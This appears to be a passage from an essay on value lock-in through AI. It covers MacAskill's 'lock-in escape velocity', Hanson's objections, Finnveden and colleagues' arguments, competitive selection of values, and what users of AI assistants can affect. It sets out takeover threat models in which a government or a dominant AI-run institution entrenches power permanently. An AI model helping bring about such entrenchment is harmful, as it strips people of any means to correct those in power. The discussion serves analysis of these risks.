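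Designing new beings could also lock in values. Most future minds may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A government wouldn't need to watch or censor citizens designed to agree with it, because they could read a foreign model's criticism of their leaders every day without changing their minds. MacAskill thinks this kind of lock-in could happen without a dictator, if each generation passes on the moral views of its time and never produces people who question them.

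A world of several fixed blocs would still count as global value lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition if the surviving values were a small part of what had once been possible. Each bloc could have its own AI models, and anyone could compare them, but the differences would be permanent because nothing in any bloc could change.

Whether several powers would remain is also uncertain. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest if AI starts to speed up its own development, because even a small lead could become decisive. If AI capability doubles every year, a country with a six-month lead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. China's present lag of some months would matter little at the first rate but a great deal at the second.

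A government could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks a ruler could begin the process before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. Foreign rivals could interrupt it at any stage, so a single government could do this more easily at home than across the world.

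### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power would dominate for so long. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality produces neither dominance nor stable values. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software also goes wrong over time, even though it doesn't age.

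Hanson concludes that lock-in by takeover would require one AI system to quickly surpass everyone else combined, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that conquered the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

*AGI and Lock-in* answers most of these objections. Nations change partly because new people keep replacing the old ones, but an institution run by AI could compare its current systems with stored originals, which a firm can't do with its founders. The argument requires only human-level AI, and it doesn't require conquest, because the major powers could reach an agreement instead. Even if aliens eventually disrupted such an institution, Finnveden and colleagues count anything that lasts for millions of years as lock-in.

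These answers are better at explaining how a dominant institution could survive than how one would arise among competitors. Hanson's doubt about the second point still has force, and much depends on whether AI progress is fast enough to turn a lead of months into dominance.

However, competition alone might lock in values. Hanson describes a second route, in which no one takes over and rivalry gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Something similar happened with farming. According to Finnveden and colleagues, it brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchical societies and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy.

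Two AI powers could undergo the same kind of selection. Suppose they start out equal, but one reinvests nearly everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends more on its citizens' leisure and grows by 8%. After a century, the first economy is about six times as large as the second. If economic size brings military power, the taste for leisure may disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it.

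Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could weaken this effect. Loyal AI systems might be equally good at engineering or war whatever ultimate values they served, so a generous society would no longer have to become ruthless to compete. And once one coalition was far ahead, a weak rival's values would not give it enough of an advantage to catch up. But the first argument works only if the generous society is willing to put off its generosity, because a society that insists on spending the money now will still fall behind.

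Hanson thinks that central authorities regulating competition would make values converge much faster than competition itself would. This is an objection to the remedies in MacAskill's book, which proposes a long period of global reflection before any irreversible decision, and international rules that stop any one country from becoming too populous. MacAskill concedes that preventing a thorough lock-in requires locking in some institutions first. Anyone who wanted to guarantee a lasting variety of AI developers would face the same difficulty, because an authority strong enough to stop every government from shutting out foreign models would also be strong enough to do many other things.

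### What users can affect

Users have the most influence over lock-in through beliefs, because their trust is part of the feedback loop. In the model from *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, users lower λ₂ when they give the assistant less weight, and they add evidence it did not supply when they check a claim against the world. Users can also keep in mind that an assistant may agree with them because it learned from people like them. A foreign assistant can help users find what a domestic one omits, but people who average the two assistants' answers make the two countries' populations more alike.

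If competition selects values, users take part in the selection, because their subscriptions and attention help determine which assistants survive. People who choose the most agreeable assistant make it harder for developers to offer anything else. A few thousand subscribers might keep a small assistant with dissenting views in business, but they have little influence on which countries prosper. Governments and large companies have more, because they buy far more AI than any individual.

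If lock-in comes through power, users' choices matter mainly before it happens. While a government still needs voters, soldiers and engineers, their views on a plan to hand the police and the army over to AI matter, and a foreign model's answers may include objections that a domestic model's answers leave out. If MacAskill is right that a ruler could begin to entrench power well before the technology is complete, this period could end without anyone noticing.

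After that, foreign models might remain freely available but make no difference. Finnveden and colleagues think that a government run by loyal AI would have much less reason to censor ideas than past dictatorships had, because the public could no longer threaten it. They also think such a government could be safe from revolution and still let citizens change its policies by voting. People's beliefs would then affect policy only if the system's designers had given them a vote.
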